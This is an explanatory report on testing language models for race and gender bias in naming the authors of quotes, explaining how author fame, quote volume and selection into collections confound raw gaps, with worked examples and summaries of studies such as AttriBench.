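# Testing language models for demographic bias with attributed quotes: how to control for author fame and quote volume

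## What a quote attribution test measures, and why a raw gap misleads

A quote attribution test measures how well a language model can name the author of a quote. The tester gives the model a quote of a sentence or two, without a list of candidate authors, and checks whether it names the right person. To study bias, researchers repeat this over thousands of quotes, group the authors by race and gender, and compare how often the model correctly names the authors in each group.

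Berman, Chang, Neill and Black released one such test, AttriBench, in April 2026. Crediting authors matters because it lets readers check a claim and place it among earlier work. Radu and Rocher argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (2026) that careless citation credits ideas to famous people and does the most harm to people who already get too little recognition.

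A model is unlikely to name an author who rarely appears in its training text, and some authors appear there far more often than others. If a model names White authors more often than Black authors, a simple comparison of scores can't show whether the gap comes from unequal exposure to the two groups, different treatment of authors who appear equally often, or both.

### Right author, wrong author, nobody

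A tester can give a model Franklin D. Roosevelt's line "The only thing we have to fear is fear itself" and ask who wrote it (a direct prompt), or ask for the quote's context without asking for the author (an indirect prompt). The answer may name Roosevelt, someone else such as Winston Churchill, or nobody. An answer that names nobody may be "I don't know" or an explanation of the quote that leaves out the author.

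The usual score, accuracy, is the share of quotes for which the model names the right author. It treats a wrong name and a missing name as the same failure, though they do different damage. A wrong name gives Roosevelt's credit to Churchill, while a missing name gives it to no one. The prompt matters here too. After a direct prompt, an answer without a name has failed at the task. After an indirect prompt nobody asked for a name, so AttriBench's makers count omissions separately and call them suppression. (If the tester has also supplied text containing the author's name, a wrong name counts as suppression as well.)

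Computer scientists use nearly the same term, "quotation attribution", for the different task of working out which character speaks a line of dialogue in a novel. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (2023) describes most uses of such a system as matching each speaker to one entry on a list of characters. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's model Llama-3 long passages with every quotation numbered, along with a list of the characters and their nicknames. The model picked the right speaker about 91% of the time across 22 classic novels.

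The model could do this without remembering the books, since it scored 98% on a novel that came out after its training data ended. Michel and colleagues also replaced speakers' names in some passages with names that occur nowhere in the book, to test whether the model relied on the passage or its memory. They found that the novels it had memorized best did not get clearly higher scores overall. Specialized systems have since done better on the classics. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports a score of 94.5% on 22 novels.

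A test like AttriBench removes the surrounding page and the list of characters, so the model has only the quote and what it retained from training. This makes it mostly a test of memory, and scores are lower. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 named the right author for 27% of the quotes in one of AttriBench's two datasets. With the page and character list, a model can identify a character in a brand-new novel as well as it identifies Elizabeth Bennet, but without them it has almost no chance of naming an author who was absent from its training data.

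### Raw and adjusted gaps

The raw gap is the observed difference between two groups. The adjusted gap is the difference between members of those groups who have the same values for some chosen factors.

Pay statistics are a familiar example. *Quality of employment Gender Pay Gap*, from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports that women earned 16% less per hour than men in 2025, and warns that the figure does not compare men and women with similar jobs, work histories and education. *Gender Pay Gap*, from the country's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), puts the difference at around 6% for people who are comparable in those respects. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The adjustment does not show that the other ten points are fair, since the way men and women come to hold different jobs may itself be unfair. Destatis still describes the pay gap as a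 sign of "a lack of equal treatment".

Tests of what models remember have shown a similar pattern. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and gave credit only for a specific fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. Each person's score is the share of models that passed. Computer science faculty averaged 0.55, or about 20 of the 36 models, and gold medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, or about four. Li and Shi do not claim that the score measures merit. Models more often recognized people associated with named works, such as a method or a software tool, and faculty at some institutions scored higher than equally cited faculty elsewhere. Two groups that differ in their named works or institutions can therefore show a raw gap even if the models treat everyone alike.

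An invented example shows how fame alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a model recalls 40% of quotes by famous authors and 10% of quotes by everybody else, whatever the author's group. Famous authors wrote 60% of group A's quotes and 30% of group B's. With 1,000 quotes from each group, the results are these:

| | Quotes by famous authors | Recalled (40%) | Other quotes | Recalled (10%) | Overall score |
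|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 240 | 400 | 40 | 28% |
| Group B | 300 | 120 | 700 | 70 | 19% |

The raw gap is nine percentage points, and the model has treated nobody differently because of their group. Among famous authors both groups score 40%, and among the rest both score 10%, so the adjusted gap is zero. The nine points come from multiplying two differences:

(0.40 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.09

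Fame distorts the comparison only because it is linked to both the group and the outcome. If either link were absent, the gap would disappear. A factor with both links is called a confounder, and it can create or hide a gap between groups.

Differences in fame can just as easily hide a gap. In another invented example, famous authors wrote 30% of group A's quotes and 60% of group B's. The model recalls famous authors from group B only 25% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same. Group A scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19%, and group B scores 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19%. A tester who looked only at the raw gap would report equality, even though the model recalls famous authors from group A 40% of the time and equally famous authors from group B 25% of the time.

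One way to estimate the adjusted gap is matching, which pairs people from different groups who are alike on chosen factors and compares only those people. Applied to the quotes in the table, matching pairs group B's 300 famous quotes with 300 famous quotes from group A, and group A's 400 other quotes with 400 from group B. Each group then has 700 quotes and 160 right answers, or 22.9%, so the gap disappears. However, this discards 300 quotes per group, and the 22.9% means little by itself because it depends on which quotes were kept.

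Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, uses "matching" more broadly, for any method that balances background factors between groups, and notes that researchers apply it to racial disparities as well as to the effects of treatments. She also says researchers should choose matches without using the outcomes, a rule any bias test ought to follow. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying samples until one gave the desired result, or appear to have done so. AttriBench matches authors on search hits and number of quotes.

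A factor's link with both group and outcome does not by itself justify adjusting for it. Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder much as above, but also required the factor to come before the exposure, meaning the thing whose effect they want to know. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that controlling for some factors that fit this definition adds bias. They propose defining a confounder as a member of a minimal sufficient set, which is a set of factors that removes the confounding when all of them are held constant, but not when any are left out.

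Fame does not fit the condition about timing well. In a bias test the exposure is group membership, and people have their race and gender before they become famous. If prejudice keeps some of them out of print, fame is a mediator, which means that group membership affects the outcome partly through fame. Holding fame constant removes that part of the effect. The adjusted gap then shows only whether the model names equally famous authors from different groups equally often.

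### One prolific author can carry a group

Besides an author's fame, the quote volume in a collection can mislead. Quote volume means both how many different quotes an author has and how often each one is repeated.

In another invented example, one group has an author with 900 quotes, which the model recalls 50% of the time, and 100 authors with one quote each, which it recalls 10% of the time. Averaged over quotes, the group's score is (450 + 10) / 1,000, or 46%. Averaged over authors, it is (50 + 100 × 10) / 101, or 10.4%. A second group has 100 authors with one quote each, also recalled 10% of the time, so it scores 10% either way. The raw gap between the groups is 36 points per quote but less than half a point per author, because the larger gap comes from a single author.

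Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole hospitals or schools, rather than individuals, to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a fictional trial where the treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100 people. The average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per cluster. They call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its "estimand", and they urge investigators to choose it before choosing a method of analysis.

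In a quote test, authors correspond to hospitals. The per-quote average describes the expected result for a quote drawn at random from the collection, while the per-author average describes the result for a typical author. The two differ only when authors with many quotes do better or worse than authors with few. That seems likely in any real collection, since the people with the most quotes in circulation tend to be well known. For testing fairness to authors, it is more useful to average per author or to use the same number of quotes from each author.

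Using standard software does not settle the choice either. Analysts often handle clustered data with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each cluster its own baseline. Kahan and colleagues point out that the weight each cluster gets in such a model depends on its size and on how alike its members are. When results vary with cluster size, the estimate can differ from both averages, and a larger sample does not correct this.

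### The fame gap in a real collection

The quotes in AttriBench come from the existing JSTET collection, whose quoted authors are 82% White and 64% male. The demographic groups also differ in fame, which can bias a comparison of their averages. Unequal group sizes alone would not bias it, because a small group makes an average noisier without lowering it.

Berman and colleagues used a fame proxy, a measurable stand-in for how often public text mentions a person. Theirs was the number of Google Search hits for the author's name, expressed as a base-10 logarithm, so that each full point means ten times as many hits. In a sample of the collection, before any balancing, the averages were:

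| Group | Authors in sample | Mean log10 search hits |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,098 | 5.26 |
| Black men | 1,461 | 5.03 |
| White women | 3,945 | 5.02 |
| Black women | 847 | 4.77 |

The highest and lowest group averages differ by 0.49 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, which is about a 3.1-fold difference in hits. Converted back from logarithms, these averages are geometric means of roughly 180,000 hits for White men in the sample and 59,000 for Black women. When authors are grouped by race alone, White authors average 5.16 and Asian authors 4.66, again a threefold difference.

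The effect of that difference on accuracy depends on how steeply recall rises with fame. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises ten points for every tenfold increase in hits. Fame alone would then put White men almost five points ahead of Black women, even if race and gender had no effect on the model's answers. A raw gap of five points in this collection would not be evidence of unequal treatment, and a raw gap of fifteen would overstate the unequal treatment by half. Berman and colleagues therefore matched the groups on fame before comparing the models' scores, and White men were still ahead.

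## How fame and repetition shape what a model recalls

Matching authors on fame makes sense because fame affects how often a model names them in at least three ways. A count of search hits captures some of these effects better than others.

### From training text to a name

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Each time it sees a continuation in training, it becomes a little more likely to produce it. After enough copies of "The only thing we have to fear is fear itself", the model completes the sentence word for word from its opening. This memorization doesn't by itself teach the model who said the line, since it could learn the words perfectly from pages that never mention Roosevelt.

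To name Roosevelt, the model also needs training text with his name near the quote. If most pages that print the quote credit him, his name becomes the likely continuation when a prompt gives the quote and asks who wrote it. If enough pages credit Churchill instead, the model wrongly names Churchill.

Sometimes a model has retained neither a quote's wording nor its link to an author, and it produces a name anyway. If a line about fear and national resolve sounds like a wartime leader, the model is likely to name one of the leaders who appear most often in its training text. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AttriBench, gives such guesses as one reason for matching on the author's fame rather than on hits for the quote.

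Guessing raises famous authors' scores. Suppose a model has learned who wrote 20% of a famous poet's quotes and 20% of an obscure poet's. It guesses on the rest, and its guesses are right 5% of the time for the famous poet and never for the obscure one. The famous poet scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% and the obscure poet scores 20%, a gap of four points even though the model recalls both poets' quotes equally well.

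A tester who wants to rule out unequal exposure therefore has several things to hold constant:

| How the model reaches a name | Exposure that matters | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized wording | Copies of the quote | Hits for the exact quote |
| Learned link | Copies that carry the author's name | Co-occurrence of quote and author |
| Guess | Mentions of the author anywhere | Fame |

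Famous authors' quotes probably also circulate more widely, so AttriBench's matching on fame should remove some of the influence of the other two kinds of exposure, but it may not remove all of it. AttriBench also matches on the number of quotes, but this adds little here because it counts the different quotes in the dataset, not how often each one appears online.

### Repeating the text

In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues controlled how often models saw particular texts during training, which most studies can only observe. They trained a family of open models and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, choosing at random how many times each item appeared, from zero to 256. Because the number of copies was random, differences in memorization between items with few and many copies are effects of repetition.

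Models memorized inserted text better when the training data contained more copies of it. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorized the text less well than one trained on 100 billion. Models with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, needed fewer copies than models with 1 billion. When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer had it memorized.

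Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, using download counts to measure popularity. They expected the models to memorize the popular books better, since other pages in the training text were more likely to discuss them. When the passages were repeated equally often, the smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. Fame seems to add little to memory for exact wording once the number of copies is the same. This doesn't show whether fame helps a model name the author, which is a different task.

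The inserted biographies come closer to that task, because they tie facts to a name. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model could fill in missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at answering from the name alone. If quotes work the same way, varied discussion of a line helps a model recall its author more than identical copies on quote websites do.

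### Putting the name beside the quote

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

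Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, which could also explain this correlation. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions from its training text, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had had few, because the first model mostly got those wrong too. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text and made the second model slightly worse in general, which may explain a small part of the drop.

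Counting mentions of only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, found something similar for questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They compared the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and the number of Wikipedia articles containing both. Co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with accuracy after they controlled for the other two. This is a problem for a test that matches authors only on fame, because two authors can have the same number of search hits while one appears beside her quotes far more often.

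The form of a name also affects recall. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models with public training text the same factual questions under different names for the same subject, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In a preliminary test with the open model Pythia-12B, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs. Accuracy correlated both with how often the particular name appeared and with how often the subject appeared under all names combined. The combined frequency often helped predict accuracy even after accounting for the frequency of the particular name.

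In those questions the name was part of the prompt, whereas in a quote test it is the answer. Still, a search for one spelling may undercount mentions of an author with a pen name, a married name or several transliterations. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia text in which every mention of a person or thing was labeled, and found that they learned facts better when the text named the subject. This suggests that a model learns who wrote a quote better from a page that repeats the author's name than from one that introduces the quote with "she wrote".

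### Guessing when memory fails

Invented references provide some of the clearest examples of guessing. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These filler names reflect how common a surname is rather than how famous anyone with that name is.

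Ni and colleagues found that 40% to 70% of the wrong answers given by an older version of ChatGPT, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right ones. They measured popularity by the number of linked Wikipedia pages in different languages. Wrong birthplaces had a median of 186 pages, compared with 75 for the right ones. The difference was small for song performers, with medians of 39 for wrong answers and 31.5 for right ones. Wrong film directors were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21. Directors and performers resemble quote authors more than cities do, so these results only weakly support the idea that a model that can't recall the answer will name someone famous.

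Frequency can also cause errors when the model does have some relevant knowledge. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined pairs of facts whose prompts share much of their wording, where one fact is more common in training text than the other. The common fact tended to displace the rare one, and the error rate rose with the logarithm of their relative popularity:

R = α log(P / P_c)

Here R is the error rate, P is how much more popular the common fact is, and α and P_c are constants estimated from the data. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. A little-known writer whose line resembles a famous one could lose credit this way.

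A model can make more of these errors about famous subjects, as well as give more right answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and sorted the answers of LLaMA-3-8B, another small open model. For the most viewed subjects, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were errors that drew on a real association with the subject. For the least viewed subjects, 5% were correct, 1% were errors based on a real association, and nearly all the rest were errors without one.

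*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) tested how popular names influence models' answers by changing the wrong options in four-option multiple-choice questions. It measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. The baseline version used three wrong options chosen at random. A "trap" version used the most popular wrong options available, all more popular than the right answer.

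Across 22 open models, choosing a more popular option correlated strongly with being wrong in the trap version. The design mostly explains this correlation, because every wrong option in that version is more popular than the right one. Accuracy is a fairer test, and it barely changed for several of the models. On one set of questions, Llama-3-8B went from 44.9% to 45.5% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 31.2% to 31.1%. Abdallah and colleagues point out that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out.

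The choice of wrong answer did change. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked one of the two most popular options in 66% of the trap questions. If it had spread its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 46%. For this model, popularity seems to have affected which wrong answer it chose more than how often it was wrong.

Stronger models did lose accuracy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% at baseline, 58.7% in the trap version and 67.3% when every wrong option was less popular than the right one. The questions and right answers stayed the same, so the wrong options must have caused the difference. However, the experiment changed the competing answers and not the training text. It also gave the model a list of names, which AttriBench does not.

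Another version made "None of the above" the correct choice. The open models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. If they are just as unlikely to leave a quote without an author, they will sometimes give a wrong name instead of none.

### How steeply recall rises with fame

Berman and colleagues sorted the quoted authors in AttriBench into bins by the logarithm of their search hits and calculated each model's average accuracy on direct prompts in each bin. Accuracy rose with fame across the 11 models and in both datasets, and the relationship was strongest in the most accurate models. Because this is a correlation, it combines all the ways famous authors differ from others, including how often people repeat their quotes.

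It may look odd that better models depend more on fame. The curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to their references suggests an explanation. They scored each reference for accuracy and relevance, and modeled the average score, q, for 16 open models as

q = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function σ draws an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near one. Its slope says how much q gains from a tenfold increase in S, and equals 0.46 × q × (1 − q):

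| Current score | Approximate gain from tenfold exposure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points |
| 25% | 9 points |
| 50% | 12 points |
| 90% | 4 points |

A weak model identifies almost no authors correctly, so extra exposure to an author has little visible effect. The best models on AttriBench name the right author for about a quarter of the quotes, and several others for fewer than 10%, so extra exposure should affect the best models' accuracy more.

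With these slopes, the difference in fame between White men and Black women in the unmatched collection would alone produce a gap of about one point in a model that scores 5% and about four points in a model that scores 25%. A raw gap that widens across model generations therefore does not prove that newer models treat the groups less equally. The slope for quotes may well differ, since Smith and colleagues measured topics rather than authors. They also describe their study as correlational and say that controlled training experiments would be needed to establish cause.

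Their results also show that fame limits what small models can recall. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Models also recall more about researchers who are highly cited. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers, about half of them from the most cited quarter of their field and region and half from the least cited. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited group and 0.35 for the other, where the score is roughly the share of coauthors in the OpenAlex database that the model recovered. All three models scored almost the same for less cited researchers, at 0.32 to 0.35, so the best model's advantage was almost entirely on highly cited researchers.

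Highly cited researchers also tend to have more coauthors, which gives a guessed surname more chances to match. The study's matching rule was also loose, accepting surnames that were only 60% similar. When Kalhor and Mashhadi required 90% similarity, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The highly cited group still scored higher, but citations are only a proxy for exposure, and the comparison shows only a correlation.

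The evidence on recommended papers is less clear. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked three chatbots for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI. The abstract describes a tendency to recommend highly cited work, but the results section rejects the hypothesis that the models favor highly cited papers. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on an expert list, but that list was a demanding standard because it was partly a ranking by citations.

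In a separate task, Tian and colleagues asked models to name important scholars and found no significant skew by gender, race or country. They again compared the answers with an expert list, so they would miss any imbalance that the models and the experts share.

Frequency may matter much less when the model has a text to read. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with searchable training text, on questions about 100 documents, then replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones. The resulting drop in accuracy was not clearly related to how often the original names appeared in training (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). The study averaged frequency over all the names in a document, a crude measure that could hide a real effect, but the result fits what Michel and colleagues found with memorized novels.

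## Deciding whether to hold fame constant

Before collecting quotes, a tester has to decide whether to measure the raw gap between demographic groups or the gap at equal fame. The raw gap shows whose names users see, whatever the reason, while the gap at equal fame shows only how the model treats equally famous authors.

The two gaps may also need different remedies. If a gap disappears at equal fame, it probably comes from how much training text there is about each group, which a developer could try to change. If the gap remains, evening out the amount of text may not be enough.

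### The case for adjusting

Berman and colleagues adjust for fame to separate its effect from that of an author's group. Research on Wikipedia shows that adjusting can reverse a result. Several earlier studies found that biographies of women were longer on average than those of men. Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, paired biographies that shared many of Wikipedia's category labels, which cover things like occupation and nationality. In these pairs, articles about cisgender women tended to be shorter than those about comparable men and to exist in fewer languages.

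Raw comparisons can also suggest a bias that isn't there. "Footballer" and "baseball" are among the words most typical of men's biographies because Wikipedia covers more male players, not because editors leave out women's football careers. Field and colleagues add that editors have responded to earlier research, so the articles may have changed between studies. That could explain some of the disagreement about length.

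### When fame is part of the harm

The main objection to adjusting is that if discrimination kept some authors obscure, a comparison at equal fame leaves out that damage.

Citations, a common measure of fame among researchers, show how this can happen. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that conference papers in its category for women authors received 11,520 citations, 11.5% fewer than the baseline prediction of about 13,012. In journals the shortfall was 3.8%. In *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière (2025) compared first names and found that only clearly masculine ones received more citations than their share of publications would predict. They consider this consistent with implicit bias, though a correlation with names can't prove it.

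Textbook advice seems to support the objection. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) says that researchers estimating a causal effect should generally adjust for confounders but not mediators, and fame that reflects prejudice is a mediator.

Health researchers have the same argument about race and social position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that whether to adjust for social position may depend on when it is measured. Social position at birth may be a confounder produced by earlier history. By adulthood, it may be a result of how society has treated the person, so adjusting for it can hide part of the effect of race. Today's search hits are like the adult measurement because they are counted after an author's whole career. An author's year of birth is more like the measurement at birth, so adjusting for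 it is less of a problem.

Two regressions make the disagreement precise. Let G be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let F be fame:

recall = φ₀ + φ₁G

recall = θ₀ + θ₁G + θ₂F

The coefficient φ₁ is the raw gap, and θ₁ is the gap at equal fame. VanderWeele (2016) explains that researchers who treat F as a mediator generally read θ₁ as the direct effect of group membership and φ₁ − θ₁ as the indirect effect, the part that acts through F. In this report's first invented example, the raw gap is nine points and the gap at equal fame is zero, so the indirect effect is nine points.

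The calculation is the same whether fame is a confounder or a mediator. If fame is a confounder, the nine points are a distortion that the tester should remove. If it is a mediator, they are the part of the disadvantage that authors face because they are obscure. The tester can't tell which it is from the data alone, because the answer depends on how the quoted authors became famous or why they didn't.

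Reading θ₁ as a direct effect also requires assumptions. Writing in English, for example, probably makes an author both more famous online and easier for a model to recall. If the groups differ in language, some of the gap at equal fame may be due to language.

The objection shows that the adjusted gap can't measure the whole disadvantage, but it is still useful. A company can't change how critics treated novelists in 1950, but it can be held responsible if its model credits one of two equally famous novelists more often. Someone who wants to know whose ideas get credit in practice needs the raw gap. A tester should therefore report both gaps and list the factors controlled for in the adjusted one.

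AttriBench provides only half of this. Berman and colleagues report how fame differed before matching, but they tested the models only on matched authors. Running the same prompts on a random sample of the original collection would give the raw gap. Berman and colleagues chose not to match on co-occurrence partly to avoid adjusting too much.

Whether bias in the fame measure matters depends on what the measure is for. A citation count can measure exposure accurately even if it is unfair, because a paper that researchers unjustly ignored appears in fewer texts. But the same count is a misleading measure of achievement. If women receive fewer citations for equally good work, a woman with as many citations as a man has probably achieved more.

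### Who gets into the record

A quote test can include only people whose words somebody collected. If women need to achieve more than men to have their words collected, the women and men in the test are not comparable from the start.

Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016), in *Women through the glass ceiling*, looked for such a barrier on Wikipedia. They reasoned that a higher bar for women would keep out the least notable women, so the women with articles would be more notable on average than the men. They measured notability by the number of language editions with an article about the person. Across 590,741 biographies, women appeared in about 13% more editions than men of the same profession and birth decade. Among people born before 1900, women appeared in about 4% fewer, so Wagner and colleagues claim the barrier only for people born later.

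They also found that among people born since 1900, the shortage of women was greatest for those with an article in only a few languages. A higher bar for women should have the most effect in this group, because editors have to include the most famous people. The study can't show whether editors judged women more strictly or relied on books and newspapers that had already left women out.

In contrast, Field and colleagues found that Wikipedia covered women in fewer languages than comparable men. They matched on much more detailed categories than profession and birth decade, and they studied a later version of Wikipedia. Either difference could explain the conflict, so the extra 13% by itself is weak evidence of a barrier.

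A more direct test would compare people inside and outside the record. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (2019) estimated how likely male and female scholars with similar scientific achievements in three fields were to have a Wikipedia page. It reports strong evidence of discrimination at every level of success. This comparison is rarely possible for historical figures because, as Coscia points out in *The Glass Door of Wikipedia’s Notable People*, nobody can go back and collect the CVs of the women whom biased archives left out.

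An invented example shows how such a barrier affects a quote test. Suppose 400 men and 400 women have each written one quotable line, and each group has 100 excellent writers and 300 good ones. A collection includes all the men but only the excellent women. A model recalls excellent men 40% of the time and good men 10% of the time, so men score (40 + 30) / 400 = 17.5%. It recalls excellent women only 20% of the time, but women still score higher, at 20%, because the collection leaves out the good women.

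The raw gap slightly favors women, but comparing only the excellent writers shows that the model recalls the women half as often as the men, a 20-point difference. No adjustment can show how the model would treat the 300 good women, because the test contains none of their quotes.

In causal inference, entry into the collection is called a collider because gender and accomplishment both affect it. The two were unrelated among the 800 writers, but inside the collection every woman is excellent and most men are not. Matching on fame helps only to the extent that fame tracks accomplishment. If the women in a real collection are more accomplished than equally famous men, and accomplishment makes authors easier to recall, the adjusted gap will understate unequal treatment.

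The White women in AttriBench's source collection are less famous on average than the White men, unlike the pattern Wagner and colleagues found on Wikipedia. Women may still have faced a higher bar for inclusion, since those left out may be even less famous. But a tester can't assume that a quote website selected its authors the way Wikipedia did.

### Recognizing 100,000 physicists

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice between the two gaps can change a result. The researchers took 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex and gave each name to three models. They asked for the person's research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions, and instructed the model to answer "Not recognized" if it didn't recognize the person. They ran each prompt five times and checked the profiles against OpenAlex.

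They then estimated the chance of recognition for women and men, first without any adjustment and then at equal scientific impact and career stage. They did the same for having a Wikipedia page:

| | Women, raw | Men, raw | Raw gap (points) | Women, adjusted | Men, adjusted | Adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% | 2.79% | 2.00 | 1.52% | 2.34% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% | 1.27% | 0.82 | 0.59% | 1.16% | 0.57 |
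| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.59 | 0.45% | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia page | 0.64% | 1.26% | 0.62 | 1.12% | 1.07% | −0.05 |

(The gaps come from the figures before rounding.)

The adjusted figures come from a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

Pr(recognized) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × impact + β₃ × career stage)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the curve for scholarly references above. Impact covers citations and number of publications. The coefficient β₁ compares a man and a woman with the same impact and career stage.

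To turn β₁ into percentages, analysts usually predict every person's chance of recognition twice, once as a woman and once as a man, leaving everything else unchanged, and then average each set of predictions. This is why the women's figure for Claude rises from 0.80% to 1.52%. The second number estimates the rate for women who have the same mix of citations, publications and career stages as the whole sample, not the rate for the actual women in it.

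For Claude, the adjustment removes 1.18 of the 2.00 points, or 59% of the raw gap. Men are 3.5 times as likely as women to be recognized before the adjustment and 1.5 times as likely after it. For Gemini, the adjustment removes only about 30%. A tester who reported only the raw gap would rank Claude as by far the most unequal of the three models, but the adjustment removes much of the difference between Claude and Gemini.

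The size of a gap also depends on how well known the people are. Liu and colleagues give the effect of group membership on the probability of recognition, p, as

β₁ × p × (1 − p)

With the same β₁, the percentage-point gap is almost 13 times as large when p is 50% as when it is 2%. Among authors with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71% of men and 57% of women. The gap in this group is narrower, as the paper says, when measured as a ratio (1.25), but much wider in percentage points (14). A report on a quote test should say which scale it uses, especially when comparing famous authors with obscure ones.

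Wikipedia shows no significant gender gap after adjustment, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify inequality relative to it. This conclusion assumes that citations measure achievement fairly. If women physicists receive too few citations for their work, they must still achieve more than men to be treated the same, even when the models treat men and women with equal citations equally. The problem may be smaller in physics than in other fields, since Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière found the citation deficit weakest in the physical sciences, except among authors in the middle of the author list.

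The checking procedure could have affected the gender gap too. A profile counted only if its gender and region exactly matched the database, but the prompt didn't ask for a gender or pronoun. If a model described physicists as men by default, an otherwise correct profile of a woman could fail.

A smaller experiment reversed the task, which makes it more like quote attribution. The researchers described scientists and asked the model to name them. Given the field and affiliations, the model named 26% of women and 27% of men. When they added publications, it named 47% of women (95% confidence interval 35% to 59%) and 42% of men. The uncertainty is large, but the results show no sign of the male advantage found in the main test. A gap in describing people from their names may not carry over to naming people from their work.

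Liu and colleagues report verified match rates of 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. These must measure something different from the rates in the table, because an overall rate of 14.4% can't be an average of 0.80% and 2.79%. The paper describes the match rates as shares "among the output", which suggests that they exclude physicists for whom the model gave no profile. They should not be read as the share of all 100,000 physicists whom each model knew.

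Regional gaps remained after the same adjustment for impact and career stage:

| Region of affiliation | Recognized by Claude | Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.28% | 1.63% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.06% |
| Oceania | 2.30% | 1.42% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.04% | 0.69% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.53% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.60% |

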